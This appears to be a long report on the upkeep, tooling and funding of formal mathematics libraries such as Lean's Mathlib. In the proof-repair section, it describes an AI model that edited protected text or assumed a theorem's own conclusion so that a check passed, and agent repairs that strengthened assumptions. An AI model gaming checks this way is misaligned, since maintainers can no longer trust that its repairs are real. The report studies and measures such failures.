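Central repair usually takes less work in total. Suppose a change breaks 50 projects. The person who made it knows what to look for and might need ten minutes for each, or about eight hours. If the 50 project owners each spend an hour working out what happened, that takes 50 hours. But with central repair, one person has to do all eight hours of work and may decide that the improvement isn't worth it. Mathlib's policy means less work for the people who propose improvements, but much of the work falls on others who had no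 say.

Ilin tested how many unrepaired projects in Lean Pool, the AI-maintained archive of Lean projects, broke under each of six successive upgrades of Lean and Mathlib. Four upgrades moved to the next version's first test release. Three of these broke between 64% and 75% of the projects, but the fourth broke only 2%. An upgrade between two test releases of the same version broke 13%. The last upgrade, from a test release of Lean 4.34.0 to the final release, broke 51%, even though Lean's version number had barely changed. The repairs included adapting code to changes in Mathlib.

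### One project, two versions of Mathlib

The usual defence against all this is pinning: recording the exact version of each dependency and using only that one. Instructions that omit the version can stop working without anyone noticing. Of the 25 sets of instructions that Artificial Wasteland had published for rechecking its Lean files, only one named a version of Lean. A reader who followed the instructions for another file using the latest Lean got three errors.

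Pinning protects a finished proof, but it can make two proofs hard to combine. Suppose a mathematician wants to use two Lean projects together. One proves the Artin–Wedderburn theorem, which describes certain rings in terms of matrices. The other develops the Brauer group, which classifies a related kind of algebra. According to Ilin, the first project originally used a test release of Lean 4.14.0, from late 2024, and the second used a test release of Lean 4.26.0, from late 2025. Each project needs a version of Mathlib from the same period as its Lean release.

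The new project can't load both copies of Mathlib. Lean's build tool, Lake, allows one version of each library per project, and files compiled by one version of Lean don't work in another. Even if the project could load both, it would have two separate definitions of a ring. A theorem about the old rings wouldn't apply to the new ones until somebody proved how the two definitions are connected.

The mathematician has several options:

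- Move the Artin–Wedderburn project forward by a year. Many of the deprecation aliases will have gone by then, so old names cause errors instead of helpful warnings.
- Move the Brauer group project back by a year, and prove again whatever the older Mathlib lacks.
- Move both to the current version. This is more work now but makes the next upgrade easier.
- Copy the few files needed into the new project and repair only those. This is quick, but it creates another copy that someone has to maintain.

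Since *Lean 4.26.0* (Lean Language Reference, 2025), a project can also specify a range of versions for a dependency instead of an exact one, and Lake picks the newest version in the range. This helps only if both projects have published versions that work with the same Mathlib. Lean Pool solved the problem for this pair by repairing both projects and keeping them on a common version.

Conflicts become more likely as a project adds dependencies. Suppose a project uses five libraries and can't upgrade to a new Lean release until the slowest of them is ready. If each library independently has an 80% chance of being ready within a month of the release, the chance that all five are ready by then is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

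Version pins also limit research on proof tools. *Lean Refactor* (2026) tested a proof-shortening system on three versions of Lean, but had to use self-contained competition problems for the cross-version test. Research projects depend so heavily on their own versions of Lean and Mathlib that changing versions would have stopped them from compiling, regardless of how good the shortened proofs were.

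### The move from Lean 3 to Lean 4

The largest breaking change in Mathlib's history was the move from Lean 3 to Lean 4. Lean 4 is for practical purposes a different language and is not backwards compatible, so no Mathlib file could be used in it without translation.

Baanen and colleagues describe how the community moved the library from Lean 3 to Lean 4 between 2021 and 2023. Carneiro wrote a program called mathport, which translated the code automatically but imperfectly. A small group rebuilt the common tactics, the commands used to construct proofs. Once these were ready, in October and November 2022, a much larger group began a coordinated port of the mathematical files. They moved about a million lines in ten months, at roughly a dozen files a day.

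The porters could not always translate faithfully. To avoid delays, they left a "porting note" wherever they had to use a workaround. By the summer of 2023 the port was complete and Mathlib had well over 5,000 of these notes, or about one for every 200 lines. Pietro Monticone sorted and classified them in early 2024. In the first quarter of 2025, Baanen, Morrison and Commelin dealt with more than two thirds of them. Many had become unnecessary because Lean 4 had gained new features. Roughly 1,500 were left when Baanen and colleagues wrote their paper in 2025, two years after the port had officially ended.

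The decision to leave notes was probably right. A partly ported library is of limited use, because a file can't compile until everything it imports has been ported. Finding the best solution to each of 5,000 problems during the port would have delayed the whole library, and Lean's later improvements would have made some of that work pointless.

Material outside Mathlib often stayed in Lean 3 until someone translated it separately. *Discover and Prove* (2026) used FIMO, a set of olympiad problems that was publicly available only in Lean 3. Mathport existed by then, but many statements did not translate cleanly because tactics had new names and Mathlib had been reorganised. Annotators moved every problem to Lean 4 and checked that each statement kept its original meaning. They also found about 20 errors in the original FIMO statements.

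AI agents have since made a comparable move between two proof assistants much faster. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that the agents ported CompCert, a verified C compiler, from Rocq to Lean in six weeks and completed all 4,908 proof obligations. A human expert decided when to start new sessions and which files to finish next, but contributed no technical proof ideas.

At one point the agents were trying to prove a statement about floating-point numbers that was false because the translation had omitted two assumptions. They constructed a counterexample, which Lean's kernel checked, and this justified correcting the statement instead of continuing to look for a proof. A counterexample could not have exposed an assumption added by mistake.

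### Repairing proofs automatically

Most research on automatic proof repair before 2025 dealt with one type of change at a time, such as a changed data type in Rocq. Real upgrades combine many types. Luan and colleagues studied how people had repaired the failures in the Isabelle archive:

- 36% needed refactoring, such as replacing an old name or changing the order of arguments.
- 22% needed only a different final step in a proof.
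- 21% needed new definitions or new proofs.
- 10% needed changes to imports or the hiding of a conflicting name.

They also tried Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that sends a goal to several automatic provers and turns their answer into a proof. It repaired 5% of the proof errors they gave it from the upgrade to Isabelle2021-1, 20% from the next upgrade and 54% from the upgrade to Isabelle2023. Better versions of Sledgehammer may explain part of the increase, and the later failures may also have been easier to repair.

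How a proof is written affects how easy it is to repair. An older style in Isabelle, the apply-script, is a list of commands that don't mention the goals they act on. If an early command starts to do slightly more than before, the later ones act on the wrong goal or find nothing left to prove. Structured proofs state each intermediate goal, which confines the failure to one place. *Apply2Isar* (2026) presents a tool that converts apply-scripts into structured proofs. Its developers tested it on 4,461 proofs from the archive, and many of the failures arose because Isabelle doesn't always print formulas in a form that it can read back.

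AI agents can now do most of the routine work of an upgrade. When the final release of Lean 4.34.0 broke 97 projects in Lean Pool, Ilin assigned each to a separate repair job, and 95 of the jobs succeeded. The combined archive still had errors, so the agents needed another round of repairs with some human involvement. The whole upgrade changed 5,951 lines in 639 files.

Some of these changes strengthened the assumptions of supporting theorems, for example by requiring a set to be measurable. This may have been the right response to a change in Mathlib or an easy way to make an error disappear, and a successful build does not show which. Ilin therefore describes the upgrade as evidence that the archive compiles, not that every statement is equivalent to its earlier version.

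In *CAPRI*, Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) measured how often an AI repair changes something it shouldn't. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 twelve broken Isabelle proofs and tested five ways of working, with three attempts at each proof. The model was allowed to change only the proof. A separate program compared the files before and after, and rejected any repair that changed even one character elsewhere.

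Of the 180 runs, 138 produced a valid repair. In another six, Isabelle accepted the result but the model had changed protected text. In one of these, the model added the theorem's conclusion to its assumptions, which made the proof trivial. All six came from the two setups in which the model could edit the whole file and try again after an error. Isabelle accepted 69 results from these setups, so about 9% of those were not real repairs.

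Letting the model see and replace only the proof eliminated the problem. That setup produced 29 valid repairs in 36 runs, only slightly fewer than the 31 from a similar setup with access to the whole file. The experiment was small, and the proofs came from the researchers' own projects. In half of the cases, the researchers had simply deleted a working proof, and these were easier to repair than the real failures. The success rates may therefore be too high for an ordinary upgrade.

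A strict limit on edits is also impractical for some upgrades. If Mathlib changes the form of a definition, a downstream project may have to rewrite its theorem statements, and a person should then review the new ones. A changed definition is harder to notice when the project's own files stay the same, as in the example of "twice", because comparing those files does not reveal the problem.

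## What upkeep costs as a library grows

Maintenance keeps a library's existing code working, consistent and reasonably fast. Its most visible part is repairing code after an upgrade. Adding a theorem is new work, but fixing its proof after a Lean release is maintenance, as is moving the theorem to a better file or merging it with a duplicate. Repairs in downstream projects are not part of the library's maintenance.

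Mathlib's maintainers promise to look after accepted code indefinitely. The promise covers adjustments needed, in the Lean community's words, "for any reason", with no exception for code that nobody uses.

Accepting a contribution therefore commits maintainers to years of upkeep. If 1,000 lines of Lean needed four hours of upkeep a year (an invented figure), they would need 80 hours over 20 years, possibly more than the author spent writing them.

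*Proof Robustness in ACL2* (2021), a report on 20 years of maintaining proofs for the theorem prover ACL2, points out that a large collection of working proofs also helps developers judge proposed changes to the prover and its libraries. If a change breaks hundreds of old proofs, the developers find out before releasing it.

### Linters

Linters reduce upkeep by catching fragile code before it enters the library. In 2025 Baanen and colleagues counted 26 syntax linters in Mathlib, ten more in the libraries it depends on, and 17 environment linters. A syntax linter examines each command as Lean processes it and warns the author immediately. An environment linter runs after everything has compiled, so it can check a declaration against the rest of the library.

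One syntax linter enforces a rule about combining tactics. This proof works today but breaks the rule:

```lean
example (a b : ℕ) (h : a * b = 6) : (a + 0) * b = 6 := by
  simp
  rw [h]
```

The tactic "simp" applies any simplification rules it can and turns the goal into a * b = 6. Then "rw [h]" replaces a * b with 6, which finishes the proof. Mathlib's contributors call "simp" flexible because it works on many kinds of goal and its result depends on the rules available. They call "rw" rigid because it makes one specific replacement and fails if the expression isn't in the goal. If somebody later added a rule that made "simp" produce b * a = 6, "rw [h]" would fail because the goal would no longer contain a * b.

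The linter therefore warns when a rigid tactic works on something that a flexible tactic has changed. Here the author could write "simpa using h", which simplifies both the goal and h before comparing them, so a new rule would affect both in the same way. The linter exempts flexible tactics with predictable output, such as "ring", which puts algebraic expressions into a standard form.

Environment linters catch mistakes that depend on several files. *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics* (van Doorn, Ebner and Lewis, 2020) describes one that looks for simplification rules that can never apply. For example, a rule for rewriting f(0 + x) is useless if "simp" has already turned 0 + x into x. The first version of this linter found more than a hundred such rules in Mathlib. Some had worked until a rule in a later file made them useless, so no one could have noticed the problem when writing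 them.

A few linters also guard against changes of meaning. Baanen and colleagues describe a prototype that warns about subtraction of natural numbers, which stops at zero, when no suitable assumption is present. Another linter flags unclosed sections, which can add unwanted hypotheses to later theorems when somebody moves code between files.

### Counting technical debt

Technical debt means shortcuts in existing code that make later changes harder. Mathlib's contributors mark many of their shortcuts, including workarounds left from the move to Lean 4. A script counts these marks every week and posts the totals to Lean Zulip, with the change since the previous week. It also reports how each pull request would change the totals, so a reviewer can ask the author to remove a new shortcut before merging.

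Baanen and colleagues warn that people tend to fix the debt that the script counts and neglect the rest. They cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Most of the workarounds from the Lean 4 port are gone, but the weekly report doesn't show whether other kinds of debt grew as they were removed. The community keeps a separate discussion thread for problems that are harder to count, such as top-level folders that no longer make sense and unwritten policies.

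### Build time

Slow builds make every other kind of maintenance slower, because people have to wait to learn what a change has broken. A server measures each change to Mathlib's main branch, and a bot reports any measurement that rises or falls by 5% or more.

Two of the largest savings came from redesigning Mathlib's type classes, which are Lean's way of recording that a type has some structure, such as an addition or an ordering. Before Lean can apply a theorem about commutative monoids to a type, it must check whether the type is one. It searches through the known classes and gives up only after trying every possibility, so failed searches can be especially slow.

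Mathlib used to have a separate class for each combination of algebraic structure and ordering, so ten structures and four kinds of ordering could require 40 classes. A search for a commutative monoid also went through the ordered versions, even when the theorem didn't involve order. Yuyang Zhao split the combined classes into three parts, as with the ordered monoids described earlier. Lean now does three smaller searches and can skip the rest if one fails. Baanen and colleagues report that this cut the time spent on such searches by 20% and made compiling Mathlib 6% faster.

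Anne Baanen made a similar change to the classes for structure-preserving maps. Previously, when Lean tried and failed to convert an expression from one type to another, it searched the whole hierarchy of maps and then the algebraic hierarchy. Separating the two hierarchies reduced the processor instructions in a full build by 19%.

If the two savings combine, they reduce the work of a build by about 24% (0.94 × 0.81 ≈ 0.76). Mathlib grew by about 32% between August 2025 and October 2026. If build work is proportional to size, growth at that rate would cancel both savings in about 14 months.

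Builds have been a harder problem for the Archive of Formal Proofs because Isabelle's developers test their changes against every entry. *Distributed Parallel Build for the Isabelle Archive of Formal Proofs* (Huch and Wenzel, 2024) reports that a build had come to take four to eight hours on a high-end server. Maintainers consider 45 minutes the longest they can reasonably wait for a result while doing something else. Significant changes to Isabelle's libraries had become so difficult that known problems often went unfixed for a long time.

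Huch and Wenzel spread the work over eight machines and wrote a scheduler that starts the critical entries early on the fastest machines. This cut the build to under 36 minutes, or just under two hours with the slowest entries included. The scheduler saved about seven minutes compared with a simpler method on the same machines, but used 65 hours of processor time instead of 37. That is probably worthwhile, since computer time is usually cheaper than a maintainer's time.

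Line counts are a poor guide to computing time. One command in the archive is three lines long and takes about 50 hours of processor time. Huch and Wenzel built all of Mathlib, then 1.4 million lines, in 28 minutes on a single fast machine. Most Mathlib users skip this build by downloading files that a server has already compiled.

### Duplicates and periodic revision

Central revision keeps a library consistent, and in Mizar it is mostly done by the Library Committee. According to *A Wiki for Mizar* (2010), about three people made most of the revisions. *Parallelizing Mizar* (2012) adds that each reorganisation meant verifying the entire library again, sometimes many times.

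Removing duplicates is a typical revision task. If two files prove the same theorem, somebody has to maintain both proofs, and users may not know which to cite. Mathlib has a linter for this, but it compares statements almost literally. It would miss the following pair:

- If n is positive and m divides n, then m ≤ n.
- If n = m × k for some k, and n is positive, then m ≤ n.

The second statement spells out what "divides" means and lists the conditions in a different order. *Hashing Theorems Modulo Rewrites and Binder Permutation Enables Equivalence Search* (Leßmann, Henniger and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that rewrites statements into a standard form, ignores the order of conditions and looks for matches. For each match, the tool constructs a proof that the two statements are equivalent, and Lean's kernel checks the proof.

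The tool took about half an hour to examine 286,264 statements from Mathlib, Lean itself and a supporting library. It found 1,747 redundant proofs, about 0.6% of the total. Mathlib's linter had missed 59% of the corresponding pairs and skipped another 14% by design.

About half of the redundant proofs seem intentional, such as an equation stated in both directions so that users can cite either one. The other 873 are candidates for cleanup, though a program assigned these labels and nobody has checked them by hand. Grabowski and Schwarzweller (2010), in *On Duplication in Mathematical Repositories*, argue that some duplication is useful, for instance when two versions of a theorem belong to different contexts. A person therefore still has to decide which duplicates to merge. Even if all 873 should be removed, they are a small part of the library, so exact duplicates probably account for little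 of Mathlib's upkeep.

### How much labour it takes

No published study appears to report the hours of upkeep per line or per release for a mathematical library. The port to Lean 4 allows a rough upper estimate for one simple kind of task. Three people dealt with at least 3,300 leftover workarounds in three months. Even if they had each spent 40 hours a week on nothing else, they would have averaged less than half an hour per workaround. Many of these had become unnecessary by then, so a typical repair could take longer.

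*Challenges and Experiences in Managing Large-Scale Proofs* (Bourke, Daum and colleagues, 2012) is still the best account of the work itself. It draws on Verisoft and L4.verified, two software verification projects in Isabelle. L4.verified, which verified the seL4 kernel, had about 390,000 lines and 22,000 lemmas, and nobody could understand every detail of it at once. In the part of the project the paper covers, maintenance began well before the project ended and gradually became the main activity.

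Several of their findings probably apply to mathematical libraries too:

- Self-discipline keeps conventions in place for a few months. After that, people follow them less and less unless somebody polices them or a program tests for them. This happened faster with proofs than with ordinary code.
- Thinking of a good name for a lemma can take longer than proving it.
- Good libraries don't emerge by themselves, because building one is rarely a project's main goal. Verisoft made one person, a "librarian", responsible for keeping each library consistent. Both projects set aside a budget for libraries and tools, and became more productive as a result.
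- A project can follow new versions of the proof assistant or stay on an old one. L4.verified upgraded about once a year. Verisoft kept the 2005 version of Isabelle and copied over the new features it needed, which works well for a project with a fixed end date.

Mathlib has no end date, so its maintainers can't choose Verisoft's option. Mathlib's linters do the kind of mechanical testing that Bourke and colleagues found necessary.

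Finding people for this work is harder than finding people to add theorems. The Rust Project, which develops the Rust programming language, observes in *What is maintenance, anyway?* (2026) that many people want to add features, which are visible and often fun. Far fewer want to maintain code continuously, especially without pay, because good maintenance is much harder to show to others.

Mathlib's maintenance load appears to be growing. *Maintenance of Lean's mathlib and the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (Brasca, 2022) reported around a million lines of code and more than 500 open pull requests in September 2022. Three years later the code had not quite doubled, but the number of open requests had tripled. Since then the number of lines per maintainer has risen from about 63,000 to 89,000, because the library has grown while the number of maintainers has not.

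### A simple model

The following model is only illustrative. It starts with Mathlib's 2.5 million lines and its 60 maintainers and reviewers, but the other numbers are invented. Suppose that upkeep takes four hours a year per 1,000 lines, or 10,000 hours in total, and that each of the 60 volunteers can give 200 hours, or 12,000 in total. The library grows by 20% a year and the number of volunteers by 5%. The volunteers start with time to spare, but the work overtakes them after

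ln(12,000 / 10,000) / ln(1.20 / 1.05) ≈ 1.4 years

The table shows what happens when one assumption changes at a time.

| Change | Hours needed after 10 years | Hours available after 10 years | Shortage begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61,900 | 19,500 | After 1.4 years |
| Twice as many volunteers at the start | 61,900 | 39,100 | After 6.6 years |
| Upkeep per line halves once | 31,000 | 19,500 | After 6.6 years |
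| Volunteers grow by 10% a year | 61,900 | 31,100 | After 2.1 years |
| Upkeep per line rises by 5% a year | 100,900 | 19,500 | After 1 year |
| Upkeep per line falls by 12.5% a year | 16,300 | 19,500 | Never |

Doubling the number of volunteers, or halving the work once, only delays the shortage by about five years. To avoid a shortage altogether, the library has to grow more slowly, the number of volunteers has to grow faster, or the upkeep per line has to keep falling.

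Maintainers can slow the library's growth by accepting less material, and they can count their volunteers. The most important unknown is the trend in upkeep per line, since nobody has measured whether it is rising or falling. Upkeep per line could rise as the library grows, because a change to a basic definition then affects more code. Better linters and automatic repair could make it fall.

### Does AI make upkeep nearly free?

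If AI agents can do the repairs, upkeep per line might fall much faster than 12.5% a year. The best evidence is Lean Pool, whose agents have repaired dozens of broken projects after a single upgrade. It would be hard to find enough volunteers to do that for every Lean release.

Agents can also do some of the less urgent work. Ilin, whose paper is mostly AI-written, reports that one round of shortening proofs across the archive removed 45,217 lines and made the build about 3% faster. Another round removed 12,515 lines but made the build 5% slower. Each result compares one build before the change and one after. Shorter code does not always take fewer resources to maintain, so someone still has to choose what to optimise.

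Reviewing the results also costs money. Lean Pool's earlier AI reviews had a median cost of about 20 cents, while six reports from a newer service had a median cost of $89 at standard prices. The archive later redesigned and paused the newer service.

Lean Pool is also an easier case than Mathlib because its projects have to compile together but don't have to share one design. Mathlib's maintainers also have to decide whether to split a class hierarchy, which of two duplicates to keep, and whether a definition is general enough. Agents could carry out many of these decisions, but there is less evidence that they can make them well for a whole library.

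Automation needs upkeep as well. Bourke and colleagues built a tool called Levity that moved lemmas to files where more people could use them. When they tried to release it for a newer version of Isabelle, several internal features it relied on no longer existed, so the tool had to be rewritten. An AI agent that works through ordinary commands and source files should be less vulnerable to such changes.

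If AI immediately removed 80% of the human work and nothing else changed, the volunteers in the model could keep up for about 13 years. But AI also makes it much easier to write new material. With the same reduction in work, but with the library growing by 60% a year instead of 20%, they would fall behind after about four years. For upkeep to stay manageable, AI has to keep reducing the human work per line at least as fast as it helps the library grow. This is more likely for repairs, which Lean can check automatically, than for design decisions, which still need a maintainer's judgment.

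## Who pays, and for what

Mathlib is free to use, and most of its maintainers work on it alongside other jobs. Since 2021, donors have committed more than $80 million to Lean and related work on AI and mathematics, but only a small part of this money pays people to maintain the library.

### Why a useful library can go short of money

Suppose a library costs $1 million a year to maintain, and 500 organisations each gain $5,000 a year from it, or $2.5 million in total. If each paid $2,000 a year, together they would cover the cost, and each would still be $3,000 better off.

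No single organisation gains enough to justify paying the full $1 million, though. A $2,000 contribution covers 0.2% of the upkeep. If benefits rise in proportion to upkeep, it is worth $5,000 to the users as a group but only $10 to the contributor. Because the licence is open, organisations can use the library without paying, so each does best by letting the others pay. If they all do this, nobody pays for the upkeep.

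A few large users can change this. If two companies each gain $600,000 a year, neither would pay $1 million alone, but if they split the bill, each comes out $100,000 ahead and everybody else benefits for free. Something similar happened to pgBackRest, a backup tool for the PostgreSQL database. According to OSS Funded's *Issue #9* (2026), the project had warned that it could not continue with only one sponsor, and a coalition of companies including Amazon Web Services (AWS) then stepped in.

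The threat of closure probably helped those companies agree. A formal library is more likely to decline slowly, as reviews take longer and fewer people repair old files, so its users may never face such a clear deadline.

Academic careers do little to reward maintenance either. A mathematician can publish a paper about a newly formalized theorem but gets little credit for repairing someone else's formalization. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which has funded open-source software for years, supports Lean outside a university partly because it considers the usual academic structures and incentives poorly suited to making software scalable, usable and sustainable (grant record, *Convergent Research*, 2023).

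### Results, tools, time and computing

Donors can pay for four things: formalizing new results, improving tools, maintainers' time and computing. The tools include the proof assistant and its editor. Maintainers' time goes into reviews, repairs and reorganisation. Computing includes the servers that build the library and, increasingly, the AI models that work on it.

Money for new results can make maintainers' time scarcer. Suppose a two-year grant produces 50,000 lines that go into Mathlib. At the invented rate used earlier, four hours a year per 1,000 lines, those lines need 200 hours of upkeep every year after the grant ends. Money for tools can free up maintainers' time if the tools make repairs easier.

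Maintenance is usually the hardest of the four to fund. Writing on behalf of the Rust programming language's funding team in *How to fund Rust contributors*, Beránek (2026) says that donors often prefer to sponsor a specific new feature. Maintenance helps developers add new features faster, but this benefit may take a long time to appear.

Paid time can greatly speed up formalization. Volunteers, some of them software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend, had been formalizing the prime number theorem in Lean. In June 2025 the Simons Foundation, which funds research in mathematics and science, brought 57 early-career researchers to New York for two weeks. According to the foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), they completed the remaining steps in five eight-hour days. A funder can advertise a finished theorem more easily than two weeks spent removing old workarounds.

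### The money behind Lean and Mathlib

Lean was a small research project for most of its first decade. For several years, only de Moura and Sebastian Ullrich, who had arrived as a visiting master's student, added code to it. In autumn 2021 the billionaire Charles Hoskinson gave Carnegie Mellon University $20 million for a centre focused on Lean. A week later, the nonprofit Convergent Research asked de Moura and Ullrich whether they wanted to turn Lean into a new kind of organisation.

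Convergent Research sets up focused research organisations (FROs), nonprofit start-ups that each work on one technical problem for a few years and then close. Lean FRO (2023) announced its launch on 25 July 2023, with a five-year mission and support from Simons Foundation International, the Sloan Foundation and Richard Merkin. Users had begun to expect a more polished product, and de Moura told the Simons Foundation that "without this money, it would be impossible to run."

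In July 2025 Alex Gerko, the founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, gave another $10 million. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*, half went to the FRO to make Lean easier to use by adding more natural language, and the other half created the Mathlib Initiative. The announcement emphasised adding mathematics to the library, but Renaissance Philanthropy later described the Initiative's work mainly as review.

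XTX Markets is also the founding donor of the AI for Math Fund, which Renaissance Philanthropy runs. The fund's first round supported 29 projects in 2025, and 14 of them feature Lean, according to a Lean FRO presentation. One of these grants pays for connections between Mathlib and a large database of number theory. Andrew Sutherland, who shares that grant, told MIT News that the development of automated theorem provers is "under-resourced".

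Renaissance Philanthropy (2025) then announced a further $13.5 million. The announcement is dated March 2025, but this must be a mistake for 2026, since applications closed on 30 March 2026. Most of the money is for grants of $100,000 to $1 million, each lasting one to two years.

| Date | Donor and sum | Recipient | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2021 | Charles Hoskinson, $20 million | Carnegie Mellon University | A centre focused on Lean |
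| 2023 | Simons Foundation International, $5 million | Lean FRO | Tools |
| 2023 | Sloan Foundation, $1,967,868 | Lean FRO | Tools |
| 2023 | Richard Merkin, sum undisclosed | Lean FRO | Tools |
| July 2025 | Alex Gerko, $5 million | Lean FRO | A new user interface |
| July 2025 | Alex Gerko, $5 million | Mathlib Initiative | Reviewers' time and infrastructure |
| 2025 | AI for Math Fund, $18 million | 29 projects | Tools, data and new results |
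| March 2026 | AI for Math Fund, $13.5 million | Further grants | Tools, data and new results |
| October 2026 | Simons Foundation, OpenAI and Anthropic, $15 million in money and resources | Mathematicians | Assessing and understanding AI results |

The known sums total about $83.5 million. Of that, only Gerko's $5 million for the Mathlib Initiative (6%) went to an organisation whose main purpose is to support Mathlib.

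This percentage understates the help that Mathlib gets. The Lean FRO roadmap for 2024–25 included staff time for the maintainers' priorities and a plan to reduce technical debt so that the library could grow to 10 million lines. Some of the money in the table also has little to do with Lean. But even on a generous count, maintenance would get much less money than new tools and research.

Public money has played a smaller part. The US National Science Foundation funds an Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics, which opened at Carnegie Mellon in September 2025. *The NSF Mathematics Institutes* (Roberts, 2026) describes a workshop that the new institute held a month later with a mathematics institute in Berkeley, where participants spent a week formalizing partial differential equations in Lean. This work, too, was mostly new mathematics.

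### How many years the money covers

Neither the Lean FRO nor the Mathlib Initiative appears to publish a budget. The closest thing is the US tax filings of Convergent Research, the FRO's legal home, which ProPublica summarises in *Convergent Research Inc*.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $11.3 million | $6.5 million | $4.8 million |
| 2023 | $100.2 million | $30.2 million | $74.6 million |
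| 2024 | $72.4 million | $47.5 million | $96.1 million |

At the end of 2024, Convergent Research had enough money for about two more years at that year's rate of spending. But the filings combine all its organisations, including several in biology and neurotechnology, and don't show how much of the money belongs to Lean. Donors may also have tied their gifts to particular projects.

Staff numbers allow a rough estimate of how long the $12 million in published gifts to the Lean FRO would last. A Lean FRO presentation gives the team as 19 people, while Breitner (2025), in *Report from the FRO*, shows 22 names. If each of 19 people costs $200,000 a year, including overheads, the team costs $3.8 million a year, and the gifts would pay for it for about three years and two months. The gifts would last about four years and two months at $150,000 per person, and about two and a half years at $250,000.

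So the published gifts would not support a team of the present size for the full five years. The FRO is not necessarily about to run out of money, because it had fewer staff at the start and the total leaves out Merkin's gift and a contribution from Convergent Research. But Gerko's gift to the FRO pays for a three-year project that began in mid-2025, so it will run out in the summer of 2028, at about the same time as the FRO's five-year mission ends.

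The model of upkeep in the previous section assumed 10,000 hours of work a year. At 1,600 working hours per person, that is just over six full-time posts, or $1.25 million a year at the same salary cost. The $5 million gift to the Mathlib Initiative would cover this for four years, or about 3.2 years if the work grew by 20% a year.

Paying for those posts permanently would take much more. An endowment that pays out 4% a year would need to hold about $31 million, nearly as much as the whole AI for Math Fund. Gerko's $5 million would support one person at the same payout rate.

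### Five ways to employ maintainers

The Archive of Formal Proofs and Mizar depend mainly on academics who do the work as part of their jobs or alongside them. Neither appears to publish a budget. This arrangement costs little and doesn't end when a particular grant does, which may help explain how Mizar's library has lasted since 1989. But it leaves a few people with a lot of work.

Publication credit also affects which work gets done. People have a reason to write an entry for the Isabelle archive because it has named authors and counts as a publication, but they get no publication for tidying up the scattered facts about polynomials that Eberl complained about.

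Inria, the French national research institute for computer science, has been a more permanent employer for Rocq developers. A public institute can keep a specialist for an entire career, which suits work that takes years to learn, but it is less able to hire ten people at once when demand jumps. Its staff also can't maintain everything people write in Rocq.

Time-limited philanthropy made it possible to hire quickly for Lean. In the presentation that gives its staff numbers, the Lean FRO reports 25 releases and more than 7,000 merged pull requests since its launch. A fixed term encourages people to choose projects they can finish within it. Maintenance has no end date, so somebody has to find new funding for it every few years.

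Companies also pay for work on Lean by employing the people who do it. The notice for a January 2026 talk by de Moura, in *The State of Lean*, lists him under both the Lean FRO and AWS. An employer can offer a good salary without requiring grant applications, but it has most reason to support the parts of a system that its own products use, and it can move people to other work when its plans change. AWS has a use for software verification, but it is harder to see which company would employ someone to maintain Mathlib's category theory.

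The Rust Project recently began paying for maintenance from a common fund. Google, AWS, OpenAI, the project's leadership council and individuals donate to the fund, and a team within the project decides whom to pay. *Announcing our first Maintainers in Residence* (Lorusso and Beránek, 2026) introduces the first six recipients, who will receive support for at least a year.

The funding team estimated the minimum number of maintainers each part of Rust needs, compared it with the number already there, and gave priority to areas that were both badly short of people and important to users. A donor funding a favourite feature would probably have picked different areas.

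One of the six recipients works full time, three work half time and two work about one day a week. Together they work about 14.5 days a week, or just under three full-time posts. Lorusso and Beránek expect to fund more people, but this is a small start for a language with such wealthy users.

Finding people was also harder than the team expected. Some maintainers already had jobs, some didn't want funding, and some teams had almost no active members left to train a newcomer. Mathlib could face the same difficulty. Many of its reviewers have university posts they may not want to leave, and a new employee would need time to learn the library before reviewing difficult changes.

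| Model | Example | Work it favours | Work that tends to suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| University posts and volunteers | Archive of Formal Proofs, Mizar | New entries with named authors | Tidying up other people's entries |
| National institute | Rocq at Inria | Long-term work on the prover | Packages by outside authors |
| Time-limited philanthropy | Lean FRO, Mathlib Initiative | Projects with results in a few years | Whatever has to continue afterwards |
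| Company employment | De Moura at AWS | Features the employer uses | Mathematics without commercial uses |
| Maintainers' fund | Rust | Reviews, repairs and neglected areas | Areas with nobody available to hire |

### The Lean FRO's deadline

The Lean FRO has aimed from the start to make Lean support itself. In 2023, the Sloan Foundation recorded a plan to create a separate Lean Foundation, and the Lean FRO named the Rust and Linux foundations as models in its 2024–25 roadmap. According to its later presentation, the Lean FRO must be self-sustaining by August 2028 and become the Lean Foundation. As of December 2026, that deadline is 20 months away.

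Almost all the published evidence of progress is technical. The roadmap for September 2026 to February 2027 contains no steps towards a foundation and no revenue target. It mentions that "customers" want Lean to come with tools for AI agents, but not whether they pay. The Lean FRO may be planning the new organisation in private, and a technical roadmap is not the obvious place to announce it.

The tax filings show that Convergent Research received $819,397 for services in 2024, which is the most the FRO could have earned that year. This was 1.1% of Convergent's revenue, and nearly all the rest came from donations. Even if all the service income had come from Lean, it would have covered only about a fifth of the estimated $3.8 million cost of today's team. Lean has become much more widely used since then, so the FRO's earnings may have risen.

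Becoming a foundation would give Lean a permanent legal home and give companies a place to send contributions, as the foundation for the seL4 kernel does, but companies would still have to decide to pay. To raise $3.8 million a year, a Lean Foundation would need 38 members paying $100,000 each, or ten paying $380,000 each.

Many companies could become members. De Moura told the Simons Foundation that a start-up founder seems to get in touch every week. Many of these companies depend on Lean for their products and would lose a lot if its development slowed. But each can hope that the others will pay, so the FRO may have to get several large users to commit at the same time.

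Mathlib's legal position is less urgent. In the thread Massot started about the Mathlib Initiative, Oliver Nash explained that the Initiative is legally a programme of Renaissance Philanthropy and can stay there indefinitely or become an independent nonprofit. It will still need more money. Massot considered outside help with payroll, hiring and legal questions essential, because nobody in the community was competent to do that work or willing to learn it.

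### Depending on one donor

The Mathlib Initiative, which Commelin leads with Nash and Adam Topaz, names only Gerko as a sponsor on its website. If XTX Markets has also provided all the money for the AI for Math Fund, Gerko and the firm account for up to $41.5 million of the $83.5 million listed above, or about half.

One risk is that a donor stops giving. If each donor has a 10% chance of stopping in a given year, a library with one donor has a 10% chance of losing all its funding that year. With five equal donors who decide independently, the expected loss is the same, but the chance of losing more than half the funding is under 1%. Five AI companies would offer less protection, because a downturn in their industry could make them all cut spending together.

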